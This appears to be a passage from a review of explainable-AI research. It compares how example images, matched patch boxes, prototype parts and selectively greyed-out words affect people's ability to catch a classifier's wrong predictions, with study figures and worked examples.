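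The researchers tested both kinds of example on 98 English speakers, who judged the model's predictions for 36 handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script they did not know. Half of the predictions were wrong. On a five-point scale of correctness, people shown typical examples rated the wrong predictions 2.49 on average, compared with 2.83 for people shown nearest neighbours. Ratings of right predictions hardly differed, at 4.33 and 4.35. People shown typical examples also judged more predictions correctly (70% against 65%) and answered faster (12.9 seconds against 15.7).

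Ford and Keane improved error detection without the loss on right predictions seen in the bird study. The gain is modest, though, and clean, centred digits are much easier to summarise with a prototype than photographs of birds. This experiment had no group without examples either. Participants rated the two kinds of explanation as about equally helpful, so their opinions alone would not have revealed the difference.

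### When people and models see different similarities

Comparing images helps only if the similarities people see are evidence about the right answer. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) studied this in *HIVE*, using models that classify images by comparing parts of them with prototypes, which are small patches taken from training images. One model, ProtoPNet, learns ten prototypes for each bird species and scores a new photograph by how closely its parts match them. Another, ProtoTree, makes a series of yes-or-no decisions, each about whether a particular prototype is present.

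The researchers ran 19 studies with 50 online workers each, including studies of two heatmap methods. The studies left out species names to stop workers from relying on prior knowledge. Workers who saw ProtoPNet's matches believed 53.6% of its wrong predictions and 73.2% of its right ones. For ProtoTree the figures were 62.8% and 66.0%, so workers could hardly tell right predictions from wrong ones. Of the wrong bird predictions, one heatmap group believed 57.6% and the other believed 67.2%.

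In a harder test, workers saw explanations for four candidate species and had to choose the right one. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. On photographs that the models had classified correctly, workers chose correctly 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree.

The workers' ratings of patch similarity had a correlation of only 0.06 with ProtoTree's scores and no significant relationship with ProtoPNet's. If the patches a model matches often look different to people even when its prediction is right, a match that looks poor gives them little reason to reject the prediction.

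*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the study for asking people to give fine-grained ratings of vague concepts, and for using an interface that hid the strength of each match and sorted the patches by class, which many of these models don't do. The study may therefore underrate the explanations. But Kim and colleagues had simplified the explanations because people in pilot tests found ProtoTree's full decision process overwhelming. More faithful explanations would also take longer to check.

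People can also overlook a similarity that should worry them. In *When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026), 59 participants rated a simulated AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. Each decision came with five similar images to show which features the AI had used. If all five shared the original's background, the AI was relying on scenery irrelevant to the danger. An instruction video had warned participants that too much similarity could mean the AI would fail on other images.

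Participants nevertheless gave the AI almost the same average rating whether the background stayed the same (55.0 out of 100) or varied (53.6). Only five of the 59 clearly preferred varied backgrounds, while 14 preferred identical ones. The experiment measured ratings of the AI rather than error detection, but its result suggests that similar images are better for checking a label than for finding out whether the model used the wrong features.

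### Neighbours that expose the model's own mistakes

An example can also include the model's prediction beside the true label, so people can see whether the model gets similar cases right. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) tried this with tables and text in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. Half of their 26 participants judged whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The other half read biographies and chose each person's profession from five options.

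Participants first judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with the AI's predictions, which were right for ten of them. For eight of the cases, they saw LIME feature attributions. For the other eight, they saw the two most similar training cases across all classes, each with its true label and the AI's prediction. Participants thought aloud as they worked with the AI.

With examples, people answered correctly about 71% of the time on both tasks. This was complementary performance, meaning they did better than either the AI alone (62.5%) or people alone (about 60%). With attributions, people scored 61% on incomes and 64% on biographies.

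The difference was larger when the AI was wrong. In the published counts, summed across both tasks, people with attributions gave the right answer in 16 of 78 cases (21%), compared with 31 of the same cases when working alone. People with examples were right in 34 of 78 (44%), compared with 38 when working alone. Examples therefore mostly prevented the harm that attributions did, and did not make people more accurate on these cases than they had been without AI.

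Much of this protection came from seeing the AI's other mistakes. When the AI was wrong about the current case, people gave the right answer in 20 of 23 cases if it had also been wrong about both examples, but in only 14 of 55 if it had been right about at least one. The AI was never wrong about both examples when its current prediction was right, so two mistakes were a reliable warning. Software could detect the same pattern and lower the displayed confidence, but the experiment didn't test such a warning without the examples.

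The recordings suggest other reasons why examples worked better. People overrode the AI when they had a strong hunch, when they disagreed with what an explanation implied about particular features, or when they saw signs that the AI was unreliable. Attributions interfered with people's hunches, and one participant complained that highlighted words made them "think less". With examples, people could read the case first and look at the explanation afterwards. Examples also taught people new cues. One participant switched from "psychologist" to "teacher" after noticing that a similar biography mentioned the same organisation.

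Chen and colleagues call their numerical analysis exploratory. Their study had few participants, most of whom had experience with machine learning, and no condition that showed the AI's prediction without an explanation.

Nguyen, Chen and colleagues note that image classifiers typically classify nearly all of their own training images correctly, so neighbours from the training set would rarely reveal a mistake. To give the same warning, a designer could instead search labelled images that the network had not seen in training.

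### Similar cases in medicine

Doctors compare new cases with old ones, and researchers have built systems that retrieve images of similar skin lesions with confirmed diagnoses. *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation* (Gassner, Barranco Garcia and colleagues, 2023) tested one such system on an expert and eight residents at a hospital in Zurich. Each diagnosed 100 images, choosing among seven kinds of lesion. After a day's break, they diagnosed the same images again, this time rotated by 180 degrees and shown with the six most similar labelled images from any category.

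Readers' accuracy rose from 62% to 84%, and they mistook 53% fewer non-melanoma lesions for melanoma. But because everyone worked without help first, some of the improvement could have come from practice. The retrieved images also amounted to a prediction, because readers could choose the most common label among the six. The closest image had the right label 84% of the time, averaged over the seven categories, so copying labels could account for much of the gain. We can't tell from the experiment whether readers noticed when the retrieved images pointed to the wrong diagnosis.

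Clinicians may not prefer being shown similar labelled images either. Gassner and colleagues cite an earlier study whose users tended to favour a list of probabilities for each diagnosis in the long term.

Retrieval may be most useful when an image shows a disease that the classifier wasn't trained to recognise, because the classifier's prediction is then bound to be wrong. Tschandl, Argenziano and colleagues (2018), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Content Based Dermatoscopic Image Retrieval*, applied networks trained on three kinds of lesion to a collection with eight. Ranking diagnoses by the labels of similar images, rather than by the networks' own probabilities, roughly doubled a standard precision score, from 0.184 to 0.368 in one test and from 0.198 to 0.403 in another. The study tested software without human readers, but it shows that a search can find labelled examples of a disease that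 the classifier can't predict.

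## Marking which parts of two images match

Correspondence explanations use boxes to mark the details that two photographs share, whereas nearest-neighbour explanations leave people to find those details themselves. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) built two image classifiers that produce correspondence explanations, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, and tested them with 709 people. The boxes helped people catch the classifiers' errors on images of birds but not on images of everyday objects.

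### How the classifiers match patches

Both classifiers begin with a nearest-neighbour search that uses ResNet-50's feature vectors to find the 50 closest training images. The search measures closeness by cosine distance, which is 0 when two vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

A whole-image vector mixes the object with its surroundings. An ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier labelled one photograph of an ibex "parachute" because the ibex stood against a cloudy blue sky and the photograph resembled pictures of parachutes. EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr therefore compare the input with the 50 shortlisted images again, dividing each image into a 7 × 7 grid of patches and using a separate vector for each patch. A patch counts as important if its vector is similar to the whole-image vector of the other photograph.

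EMD-Corr compares two images by their earth mover's distance. Each image has importance spread over its patches, and the distance is the least work needed to move the input's importance so that it matches the example's. The work of moving importance from an input patch to an example patch is the amount moved times the cosine distance between the two patches.

Suppose each image has only two patches, a head and a branch. In the input, the head has 0.6 of the importance and the branch 0.4. In the example, each has 0.5. With the distances below, this is the cheapest plan:

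| From input to example | Distance | Amount moved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head to head | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Head to branch | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Branch to head | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Branch to branch | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 |

The earth mover's distance is the total cost, 0.22. With 49 patches in each image, there are 2,401 possible pairs. EMD-Corr keeps the five pairs with the most importance moved from one patch to the other, and adds up only their costs. If it kept two pairs in the small example, they would be head to head and branch to branch, and the score would be 0.13.

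CHM-Corr finds matching patches first and measures their similarity afterwards. It uses a trained convolutional Hough matching network, which gives more weight to matches that imply similar shifts in the object's position and similar changes in its size. The network pairs each patch of the input with one patch of the example. The software then discards unimportant patches, computes the cosine similarity of each remaining pair, and adds up the five highest values.

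Either way, the software re-ranks the 50 images by their scores and predicts the most common label among the top 20. The displayed confidence is the share of those 20 images with that label. The user sees up to five of the highest-ranked images with the predicted label, each with its five pairs of patches boxed.

The researchers chose five pairs after preliminary tests. Nine or more made the picture too dense to interpret, and three gave people too little information. EMD-Corr was about as accurate with five pairs as with all 2,401. It classified 74.9% of ImageNet photographs correctly with five and 74.6% with all of them. On birds, the figures were 85.0% and 85.4%.

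The boxes mark comparisons that helped determine the label, whereas a heatmap usually comes from a separate calculation made after the model has answered. But the boxes don't fully explain the label, because the whole-image search picked the shortlist and users don't see the images among the top 20 that had other labels. A patch's vector also depends on pixels well outside its box, because each layer of ResNet-50 combines information from neighbouring areas.

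A designer would also have to accept a slower and slightly less accurate classifier. ResNet-50 alone classified 76.1% of ImageNet photographs and 85.8% of birds correctly, compared with 74.4% and 83.3% for CHM-Corr. On one graphics processor, ResNet-50 classified 1,000 ImageNet photographs in nine seconds, while re-ranking took EMD-Corr 37 minutes and CHM-Corr almost three hours. But both new classifiers did better on unusual images. Adding a small printed pattern designed to make ResNet-50 label images "toaster" reduced its accuracy to 55.0%, compared with 59.4% for EMD-Corr and 59.9% for CHM-Corr.

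### The experiment

Participants accepted or rejected a classifier's predicted labels for either ImageNet photographs or photographs of 200 bird species. Everyone saw the photograph, the predicted label and the classifier's confidence. One group judged ResNet-50's predictions without an explanation. Another saw the neighbours found by an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier. Two groups saw EMD-Corr or CHM-Corr explanations with boxes, and two more saw the same kind with the boxes hidden.

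For each group, the researchers sampled 300 predictions that were right and 300 that were wrong. Each person judged 30 predictions and saw several photographs of the predicted class before each one, so even the group without explanations had examples to compare.

The recruits were native English speakers without special expertise. After five practice examples, they had to judge ten ImageNet predictions or five bird predictions without a mistake, or leave unpaid. Some of these predictions were wrong, so the test excluded people who could not spot a clear error using the explanation they were given. A less selected group might benefit less from the explanations. The researchers also removed people who scored 55% or less in the main task. This rule is questionable because a misleading explanation would produce low scores, but it appears to have removed only six people, all from the ImageNet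 study. This left 354 people for ImageNet and 355 for birds, with 57 to 60 in each group.

The overall accuracies in the table are the published ones. The other columns are calculated from those accuracies and how often each group rejected predictions, given that half of the predictions were wrong.

| What people saw besides the prediction and confidence | Birds: right accepted | Birds: wrong rejected | Birds: all judged correctly | ImageNet: right accepted | ImageNet: wrong rejected | ImageNet: all judged correctly |
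|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ResNet-50) | 90% | 41% | 65.5% | 92% | 71% | 81.6% |
| Ordinary neighbours | 96% | 33% | 64.8% | 95% | 56% | 75.8% |
| EMD-Corr, boxes hidden | 93% | 35% | 64.1% | 95% | 60% | 77.7% |
| EMD-Corr with boxes | 85% | 50% | 67.6% | 94% | 64% | 78.9% |
| CHM-Corr, boxes hidden | 93% | 39% | 65.7% | 96% | 59% | 77.6% |
| CHM-Corr with boxes | 86% | 53% | 69.7% | 95% | 60% | 77.2% |

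### Birds: more errors caught, more right answers rejected

People who saw CHM-Corr's boxes judged 69.72% of bird predictions correctly, compared with 65.50% for people without explanations. Those who saw the boxes rejected 53.45% of the wrong predictions, compared with 41.22% for people without explanations and 33.22% for people who saw ordinary neighbours. In one case, both the ordinary classifier and CHM-Corr mislabelled a phoebe as an olive-sided flycatcher. All four people who saw ordinary neighbours accepted the label, and all three who saw CHM-Corr's boxes rejected it.

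In this experiment, people shown ordinary neighbours accepted 81.5% of all predictions, according to the original table, and about 67% of the wrong ones. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues mistakenly give 81.5% as the share of wrong predictions accepted.

People also rejected more correct predictions with CHM-Corr's boxes (14%) than without an explanation (10%) or with ordinary neighbours (4%). They may therefore have caught more errors partly because the boxes made them more suspicious in general. But overall accuracy also rose, which suspicion alone would not normally cause when half of the predictions are wrong.

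People were more accurate when boxes marked the matching patches than when they saw the similar images alone. Their accuracy rose from 65.7% to 69.7% with CHM-Corr and from 64.1% to 67.6% with EMD-Corr, and both differences were statistically significant. These comparisons are the most informative because, within each pair, the same classifier made the predictions and chose the images.

But whether the boxes would be useful in practice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. CHM-Corr is right about 83% of the time on birds. If people behaved as they did in the experiment, then for every 100 predictions the boxes would help them catch between two and three more errors but also lead them to reject between five and six more right answers. The boxes would be worth adding only if missing an error did more than twice as much harm as rejecting a right answer.

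The boxes also did little to help people tell apart the most confusing pairs of species. The error that CHM-Corr's users accepted most often was calling a great grey shrike a loggerhead shrike. Twenty people accepted it with the boxes and 19 without. Fifteen in each group accepted "western gull" for a California gull. If two species differ only in a small detail, five pairs of well-matched patches may all look convincing but not include that detail.

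### ImageNet: people did best without an explanation

On everyday objects, people without explanations judged 81.56% of predictions correctly, more than any group with explanations. They also rejected 71% of the wrong predictions, while the other groups rejected between 56% and 64%.

Adding the boxes did not significantly change accuracy, which rose by about one point for EMD-Corr and fell slightly for CHM-Corr. EMD-Corr users who saw boxes were significantly more accurate than people who saw ordinary neighbours (78.9% against 75.8%). But EMD-Corr users without boxes scored 77.7%, so most of that advantage came from the classifier and the examples it chose.

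People usually know what an everyday object looks like, so they learn little from examples, which may even lead them to abandon a correct judgement. ResNet-50 and EMD-Corr both labelled one photograph of a tow truck as "cab". Everyone who saw the label without an explanation rejected it, but three of the six people who saw EMD-Corr's examples, with or without boxes, accepted it.

Unusually, people in this case judged the same mistake with and without an explanation. In the experiment as a whole, each classifier had its own set of photographs and errors, as Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen acknowledge. ResNet-50's mistakes on ImageNet may therefore have been easier to spot. In an earlier study by Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, which explained a single classifier's predictions in several ways, people shown neighbours on ImageNet did at least as well as people shown only confidence.

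The same problem weakens the bird result. The experiment shows that examples with boxes are better than the same kind of examples without them, but it doesn't show that they are better than no explanation, because nobody judged CHM-Corr's predictions unaided. An experiment that gave every group the same predictions would answer both questions.

### Why the boxes may have helped on birds

The researchers suggest that one reason is that the examples were more varied. Ranking by patches, rather than by whole images, can bring in photographs that match the input in a few places and differ elsewhere, and those differences give people reasons to reject the label. The new classifiers' examples were also more varied on two automatic measures. But the researchers measured this on photographs for which everyone shown ordinary neighbours had been wrong and everyone shown CHM-Corr's boxes had been right,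 so those photographs may not be typical.

Variety also can't explain most of the effect. People who saw CHM-Corr's varied examples without boxes rejected 39% of the wrong predictions, compared with 33% for people who saw ordinary neighbours. People who saw CHM-Corr's examples with the boxes rejected 53%.

The researchers also suggest that boxes reveal when a classifier has relied on something irrelevant. If a box marks a patch of sky, users may trust the label less. This fits the finding that users rejected more of both the wrong and the right predictions, but the experiment did not test it directly.

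A box on the background is also an unreliable sign of error. When the researchers limited CHM-Corr to comparing five body parts named in bird identification guides, such as the beak and tail, its accuracy fell from 83.3% to 81.5%. Even with 15 body parts, it reached only 82.3%. The patches CHM-Corr selected without this limit, which sometimes included background, were more useful for classification.

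Many of the correct predictions that people rejected involved missing details. In one photograph of a magnolia warbler, CHM-Corr had not boxed the stripes on the bird's belly, and both people who judged the prediction rejected it. Other photographs were too poor to show any distinctive features. The boxes may have encouraged people to look for specific evidence and reject the label when they didn't find it. This is a reasonable way to check a prediction, but it fails when the evidence is hidden.

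### Gains from dividing the work

The paper also reports complementary performance on ImageNet, but this result comes from hybridisation (using the AI's answer in some cases and a person's in others) and has little to do with the explanations. The researchers calculated how accurate the team would be if it accepted every AI prediction above a confidence threshold and people judged the rest. If the AI handles a share *X* of cases, the team's accuracy is *X* times the AI's accuracy on those cases, plus (1 − *X*) times people's accuracy on the others.

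For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the best threshold was 45%. The software would handle 88.5% of the photographs and be right on 89.15% of them. People had been right on 84.62% of the less confident predictions, so the team would score 0.885 × 89.15 + 0.115 × 84.62 = 88.63%. Software alone, which accepts predictions above a threshold and rejects those below it, scored 86.11%.

These people had seen no explanation, and their team was the best of the four the paper compares. CHM-Corr's team gained almost the same amount, rising from 85.36% to 87.89%. The same threshold gives 88.05% with the boxes hidden, so the boxes contributed nothing to the gain on ImageNet.

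On birds, dividing the photographs between people and software raised accuracy by an average of only 0.02 points, but the boxes made a difference. At the best threshold for CHM-Corr, people would judge 13% of the photographs. They were right on 63.58% of these with boxes and 53.19% without. The team would score 86.25% with boxes and 84.91% without, compared with 85.48% for the software alone. Asking people about the uncertain cases would therefore improve accuracy only if they saw the boxes. Even then, the team would score less than ResNet-50 alone, at 87.38%, because CHM-Corr is a weaker classifier.

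The calculation is probably too favourable to people. It takes the software's accuracy from the full collection but people's accuracy from the experiment, in which half of all predictions were wrong. ResNet-50's users judged 455 low-confidence ImageNet predictions, of which 408 (90%) were wrong, while the published figures imply that about 63% of such predictions are wrong in the full collection. Someone who rejected every low-confidence prediction without looking would have scored 90% in the experiment but only about 63% on the full collection. The gains from hybridisation could therefore be smaller than reported.

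### Later tests of patches and parts

Later studies have not clearly repeated the success on birds. *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024) asked 18 machine-learning experts to judge CHM-Corr's predictions about birds. With the standard boxes, the experts accepted 85% of right predictions and rejected 60% of wrong ones, for an overall accuracy of 72.68%. A version that let them choose the patches did no better. The study had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show how much the boxes helped.

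Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2025), in *EPIC*, developed a way to add explanations like ProtoPNet's, which match parts of the input with prototypes, to an existing classifier without changing its predictions. They showed these explanations to 60 people for each image collection, and each person answered 20 questions about whether the classifier was right. On ImageNet, people accepted 64% of right predictions and rejected 45% of wrong ones. On birds, they did worse than chance, rejecting 39% of right predictions and only 29% of wrong ones.

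Borycki and colleagues compare these results with those from earlier studies. With *InfoDisent* (2024), a related method that replaces the classifier's final stage, people accepted 81% of correct bird predictions and rejected 43% of wrong ones. With GradCAM heatmaps, the figures were 72% and 33%. The participants and photographs differed, so the comparison can't establish which method is best, but people rejected fewer than half of the wrong bird predictions with each of these explanations.

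The newest study, *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026), compared matched parts directly with heatmaps, and the heatmaps did better. In its pilot, 33 people each used four kinds of explanation to judge whether a classifier had identified a bird correctly, without seeing the predicted species' name. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right predictions accepted and the share of wrong predictions rejected. Guessing gives 50%.

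| Explanation | Wrong predictions rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM heatmap | 57.1% | 64.6% |
| Boxes matching the bird to prototypes (ProtoViT) | 44.0% | 54.7% |
| Parts matched to an example, with percentages (IsoPartFormer) | 40.8% | 53.4% |
| Parts coloured by importance (PDiscoFormer) | 24.0% | 50.8% |

There were only 99 judgements for each explanation, and the 95% intervals for GradCAM (56% to 73%) and IsoPartFormer (44% to 63%) overlap. The order also changed when people had to pick the right species from four candidates, each shown with an explanation. They succeeded 43.4% of the time with IsoPartFormer and 40.4% with GradCAM, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

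The same paper identifies a technical problem with explaining a prediction by parts. It studied vision transformers, networks in which every image patch exchanges information with every other. In existing part-based models of this type, 62% to 108% of the evidence credited to a part remained after the researchers removed the part's pixels. A box might mark a bird's beak when most of the evidence came from elsewhere in the photograph, and a user who compared beaks would be checking the wrong thing.

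Tomczyk and colleagues designed IsoPartFormer to prevent this by processing each part separately. The contributions it assigned to parts had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the effect of removing them, compared with at most 0.34 for the other part-based methods. Even so, people who used it to judge predictions did little better than chance. An accurate account of how a model reached its answer may not help someone who can't tell whether the evidence supports that answer.

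Understanding a part is also different from judging a prediction. *DisParQ* (2026) tested whether 120 people could find the region of a new image that matched a part the model had learned. They did this more reliably with the paper's method than with two earlier ones, but they did not judge whether the model's answer was right.

Matched patches may be better suited to identifying individual animals. Each zebra or sea turtle has its own pattern of markings, and conservation researchers use software to propose that two photographs show the same animal. *Pairwise Matching of Intermediate Representations for Fine-grained Explainability* (2025) proposes highlighting matched regions so that people can check these proposals faster, and reports that its method works best on patterned species. *WildMatch* (2026) draws lines connecting the ten most confident matches, such as the spots on two photographs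 of a leopard, so that an expert can inspect them before accepting the identification. A clear mismatch in a permanent pattern can rule out an identification. The evidence for the 2025 method is that automatic scores differ between correct and incorrect pairs, which suggests that people would find the correct ones more plausible. A controlled experiment would be needed to show whether experts reject more false matches with the markings than without them.

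## Showing only the reasons a user considers relevant

Correspondence explanations show only the five strongest pairs of patches. Selective explanations also leave reasons out, but they keep the ones the user would consider relevant. *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) took the idea from research on how people explain things to each other. A full account of a fatal car crash could list dozens of events, but most people would mention one or two. Tim Miller's 2019 review of the social-science literature described this selectivity as a basic property of human explanations that AI explanations lacked. Denis Hilton and Ben Slugoski showed in 1986 that people tend to mention unusual events, such as a sudden lane change, and omit commonplace ones, such as driving at 75 miles an hour on a highway.

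Imitating how people explain themselves may not help users catch errors. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that people who explain themselves are rarely trying to help the listener find flaws in their reasoning.

### How the software learns what is relevant

Lai and colleagues tested selective explanations on film reviews. A language model called BERT predicted whether each review was positive or negative, and LIME found the ten words that influenced the prediction most. Words that favoured "positive" appeared in blue and words that favoured "negative" in red, with darker shades for larger weights.

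People first mark the words that matter for judging sentiment in ten sample reviews. The software picks reviews whose influential words also occur in many others, so that a few answers apply to many reviews. It then uses the answers to predict which words the same people would consider relevant in new reviews. It represents each word as 100 numbers, which are similar for words used in similar contexts, and fits a logistic regression, a statistical model simple enough to learn from about 100 labelled words. If someone marked "superb" as relevant, the software will probably treat "excellent" as relevant too. It turns highlighted words grey if the person would probably consider them irrelevant, and leaves the other colours and the prediction unchanged.

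Suppose one model correctly predicts "positive" for the invented review "This movie is not short, but the cast is superb", and another wrongly predicts "negative". In the table, weights above zero favour "positive", and each model's prediction depends on the total of its weights.

| Word | Weight in the correct prediction | Weight in the wrong prediction | Selective version |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | +0.50 | +0.20 | Stays blue |
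| cast | +0.10 | +0.05 | Turns grey |
| this | +0.05 | −0.15 | Turns grey |
| movie | −0.05 | −0.20 | Turns grey |
| not | −0.20 | −0.25 | Turns grey |
| Total of all words | +0.40 | −0.35 | |
| Total of coloured words | +0.50 | +0.20 | |

The full explanation of the wrong prediction shows three red words and two blue ones, which looks like reasonable support for "negative". The selective version colours only "superb", which contradicts the prediction. When the prediction is correct, "superb" also stays coloured, but it agrees with the prediction.

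In the real experiment, the top ten words on the greyed-out list included "cast", "this", "movie" and "not". Greying out "not" is risky because the word reverses the meaning of "good" in a phrase like "not good". The software can't allow for this, since it treats a word as equally relevant wherever it appears.

### What the two studies found

In the first study, 118 online workers each judged the same 20 reviews, half of which the model had misclassified. One group saw ordinary LIME highlights. The other two saw selective explanations based on their own input. The open-ended group gave this input by writing down the important words in each sample review. The critique-based group agreed or disagreed with each word the model had highlighted.

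Selective explanations had no significant effect on accuracy (*p* = 0.09) or overreliance (*p* = 0.06). If anything, the open-ended group did worst on both. Its members had each named only 11 different words on average, mostly positive ones, compared with 52 in the critique-based group. As a result, the software made some poor choices for them, such as greying out "best". It made mistakes for the critique-based group too. "Bad" was one of the words it most often greyed out, probably because people tended to disagree with any highlighted word that went against the overall sentiment of the review.

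The second study used 161 new people, who gave no input. Instead, the software learned from the majority opinion of the earlier critique-based group, so everyone who saw selective explanations had the same words greyed out. Two of the four groups judged the original 20 reviews. The other two judged reviews drawn at random, half of them still misclassified, with these results:

| | Ordinary LIME highlights | Selective explanations |
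|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions accepted: overreliance | 44.4% | 31.5% |
| Right predictions rejected: underreliance | 6.4% | 4.9% |
| All predictions accepted | 69.0% | 63.3% |
| All predictions judged correctly | 74.6% | 81.8% |

The paper doesn't report underreliance, but it follows from the other figures because half of the predictions were wrong. The differences in the other three rows are statistically significant.

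With selective explanations, people caught more errors without rejecting more correct predictions, so they hadn't just become more suspicious. This is better than in the bird experiments, where people caught more errors but also rejected more correct predictions. The model was right about 85% of the time on ordinary reviews. If people accepted correct predictions and rejected wrong ones at the same rates as in the experiment, they would judge 91% of predictions on ordinary reviews correctly with selective explanations and 88% with ordinary highlights.

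On the original 20 reviews, however, selective explanations again brought no gain, and the trend was slightly negative. Lai and colleagues attribute this to the sample, because people's mistakes in the first study had clustered on two of the reviews. This is plausible, since the fixed set had only ten misclassified reviews, while the random reviews came from a pool with about 74. Still, the evidence that selective explanations reduce overreliance comes from one comparison between two groups of about 40 people.

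Neither study had a group that saw predictions without any explanation. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people worse at judging beer reviews when the AI was wrong. Selective explanations may therefore only undo some of the harm that ordinary highlights do, and showing no highlights might work just as well.

People who gave input in the first study rated the AI as more useful and the task as more mentally demanding than the control group did. Neither difference appeared in the second study, where participants gave no input, so both probably came from giving input rather than from seeing fewer coloured words. In both studies, selective explanations made people feel they understood the model better, though this effect was only marginally significant for the open-ended group. The reduction in overreliance can't have come from giving input, because the people who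 showed it had given none.

### Why greying out words can expose an error

When the model was wrong, 35.9% of the words highlighted by LIME supported the right answer. The selective version greyed out irrelevant words, and 43.5% of the words that kept their colour supported the right answer. When the model was right, the share hardly changed, from 77.7% to 79.2%. Greying out irrelevant words therefore weakened the apparent support for wrong predictions but not for right ones. But when the model was wrong, most of the words still coloured favoured the wrong answer, so readers couldn't have caught the errors just by counting colours.

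People in the second study took about as long with selective explanations as with ordinary highlights (*p* = 0.76), so the gain didn't come from faster checking either.

The selective version adds human knowledge of which words matter. The model lacked much of this knowledge because Lai and colleagues had trained it on only 200 reviews so that it would make enough mistakes to study. The best models at the time were about 95% accurate. A better model would probably rely less on words like "this" and "movie", and its remaining errors might involve words that do look relevant, such as a sarcastic "superb". Greying out the other words would then leave the words that support the wrong answer in place. A developer could also use the panel's answers to retrain the model, as some earlier researchers had done with similar feedback, which might prevent some of the errors.

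The method also needs people who know what is relevant. Most fluent readers can tell which words express an opinion about a film, but they couldn't tell which columns of a medical record are relevant. Lai and colleagues suggest collecting input from experts for such tasks.

### When the irrelevant reason was the warning sign

Selection can also hide an error. Suppose a model predicts that "Superb cast, but I left this movie after ten minutes" is positive, with weights of +0.30 for "movie", +0.20 for "this" and +0.10 for "superb". The full explanation shows that five-sixths of the support comes from words unrelated to quality, a good reason to doubt the prediction. In the selective version, only "superb" keeps its colour, so the prediction looks sensible.

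The think-aloud study by Chen and colleagues showed that people use bad reasons as a warning that a prediction may be wrong. Removing a bad reason hides it from everyone, while greying it out still lets an attentive reader find it.

Showing people only the reasons they consider relevant can badly mislead them, as Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) showed in *How do I fool you?*. They built a classifier that predicted whether defendants released on bail would flee or reoffend. It used race and gender, the two features that a group of law students most wanted to exclude, and ignored previous jail terms and missed court dates, the two they most wanted to include. The researchers then asked 41 of the students whether they would trust the classifier enough to deploy it. Each student saw either its real rules or one of three simpler sets of rules that reproduced at least 97% of its predictions.

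| What the students saw | Would trust the classifier |
|---|---|
| The real rules | 9.1% |
| Imitation with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 10% |
| Imitation with none of these four features | 70% |
| Imitation with jail terms and missed court dates only | 88% |

An imitation of a model can leave out race and still match the model's predictions because other features are correlated with race. High agreement with the model therefore does not guarantee that an explanation contains the model's real reasons. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's study, each group had only about ten students, and they judged the classifier as a whole rather than individual predictions, but the differences between groups were very large. Six other students explored the classifier's behaviour themselves, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it.

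Lai and colleagues' software greys out real reasons rather than inventing new ones, so it is less deceptive than these imitations, but it too keeps what people expect to see. When users need to know how the model really works, Lai and colleagues recommend leaving the original explanation intact and highlighting the relevant parts. For developers debugging a model, they suggest selecting the reasons that look abnormal instead. This distinction is also useful for oversight, because someone judging one review needs to see the evidence about that review, while someone deciding whether to use the model at all needs to see its strangest reasons.

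A strange reason isn't always a bad one, though. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024) examines words that look irrelevant or even contradictory but do help predict sentiment, and traces them to patterns in the training data. A reader who rejected every prediction based on such words would reject some correct ones. Strange reasons can also distract readers. According to *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (2023), which describes a field experiment with job counsellors, an explanation can draw people's attention to a feature that conflicts with their beliefs and away from other relevant features.

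Leaving reasons out also risks people filling the gaps themselves. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people about explanations of credit decisions. When an explanation lacked the information they wanted, they often made up a plausible answer without realising it. More explanations didn't reliably correct the mistake. In a follow-up with 316 participants, a chatbot that also pointed out what the current explanation could not establish made people better at recognising unsupported conclusions. The study tested whether people understood explanations, not whether they caught wrong predictions, but a designer of selective explanations could borrow the idea by stating how much of the model's support came from greyed-out words.

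### Adapting explanations to the individual

Lai and colleagues found that explanations based on a panel's input reduced overreliance, so the reduction didn't require a separate explanation for each user. Other researchers have tried to get more from personalisation by adapting to users' trust, personality or expertise.

Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, asked people to rate their trust in an AI from 0 to 10 after each of 30 problems. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. For each problem, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, answered again, and learned the correct answer. If a person's trust was above 8, the AI's next answer came with reasons it might be wrong. If it was below 5, the AI's next answer came with reasons in its favour.

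Most of the experiments used a simulated AI, but one used the language model Llama 3.1 and 60 people. The researchers counted only problems where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. When trust was high, people switched to a wrong AI answer 42.4% of the time with the adaptive explanations and 56.4% without them. When trust was low, the share of correct AI answers that people rejected fell from 65.1% to 44.4% with the adaptive explanations. In the experiments with a simulated AI, always giving reasons against the AI's answer worked less well than giving them only when trust was high.

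These comparisons are imperfect because the explanations could affect people's trust, so the moments of high trust in the two groups may have involved different kinds of people or problems. The gains were smaller when the researchers counted all disagreements with the simulated AI, regardless of the person's trust. Making people wait ten seconds when their trust was high also reduced overreliance, so part of the benefit may come from slowing down. The method also depends on asking people about their trust, because none of the five ways the researchers tried to infer it from past interactions reliably identified when it was high or low.

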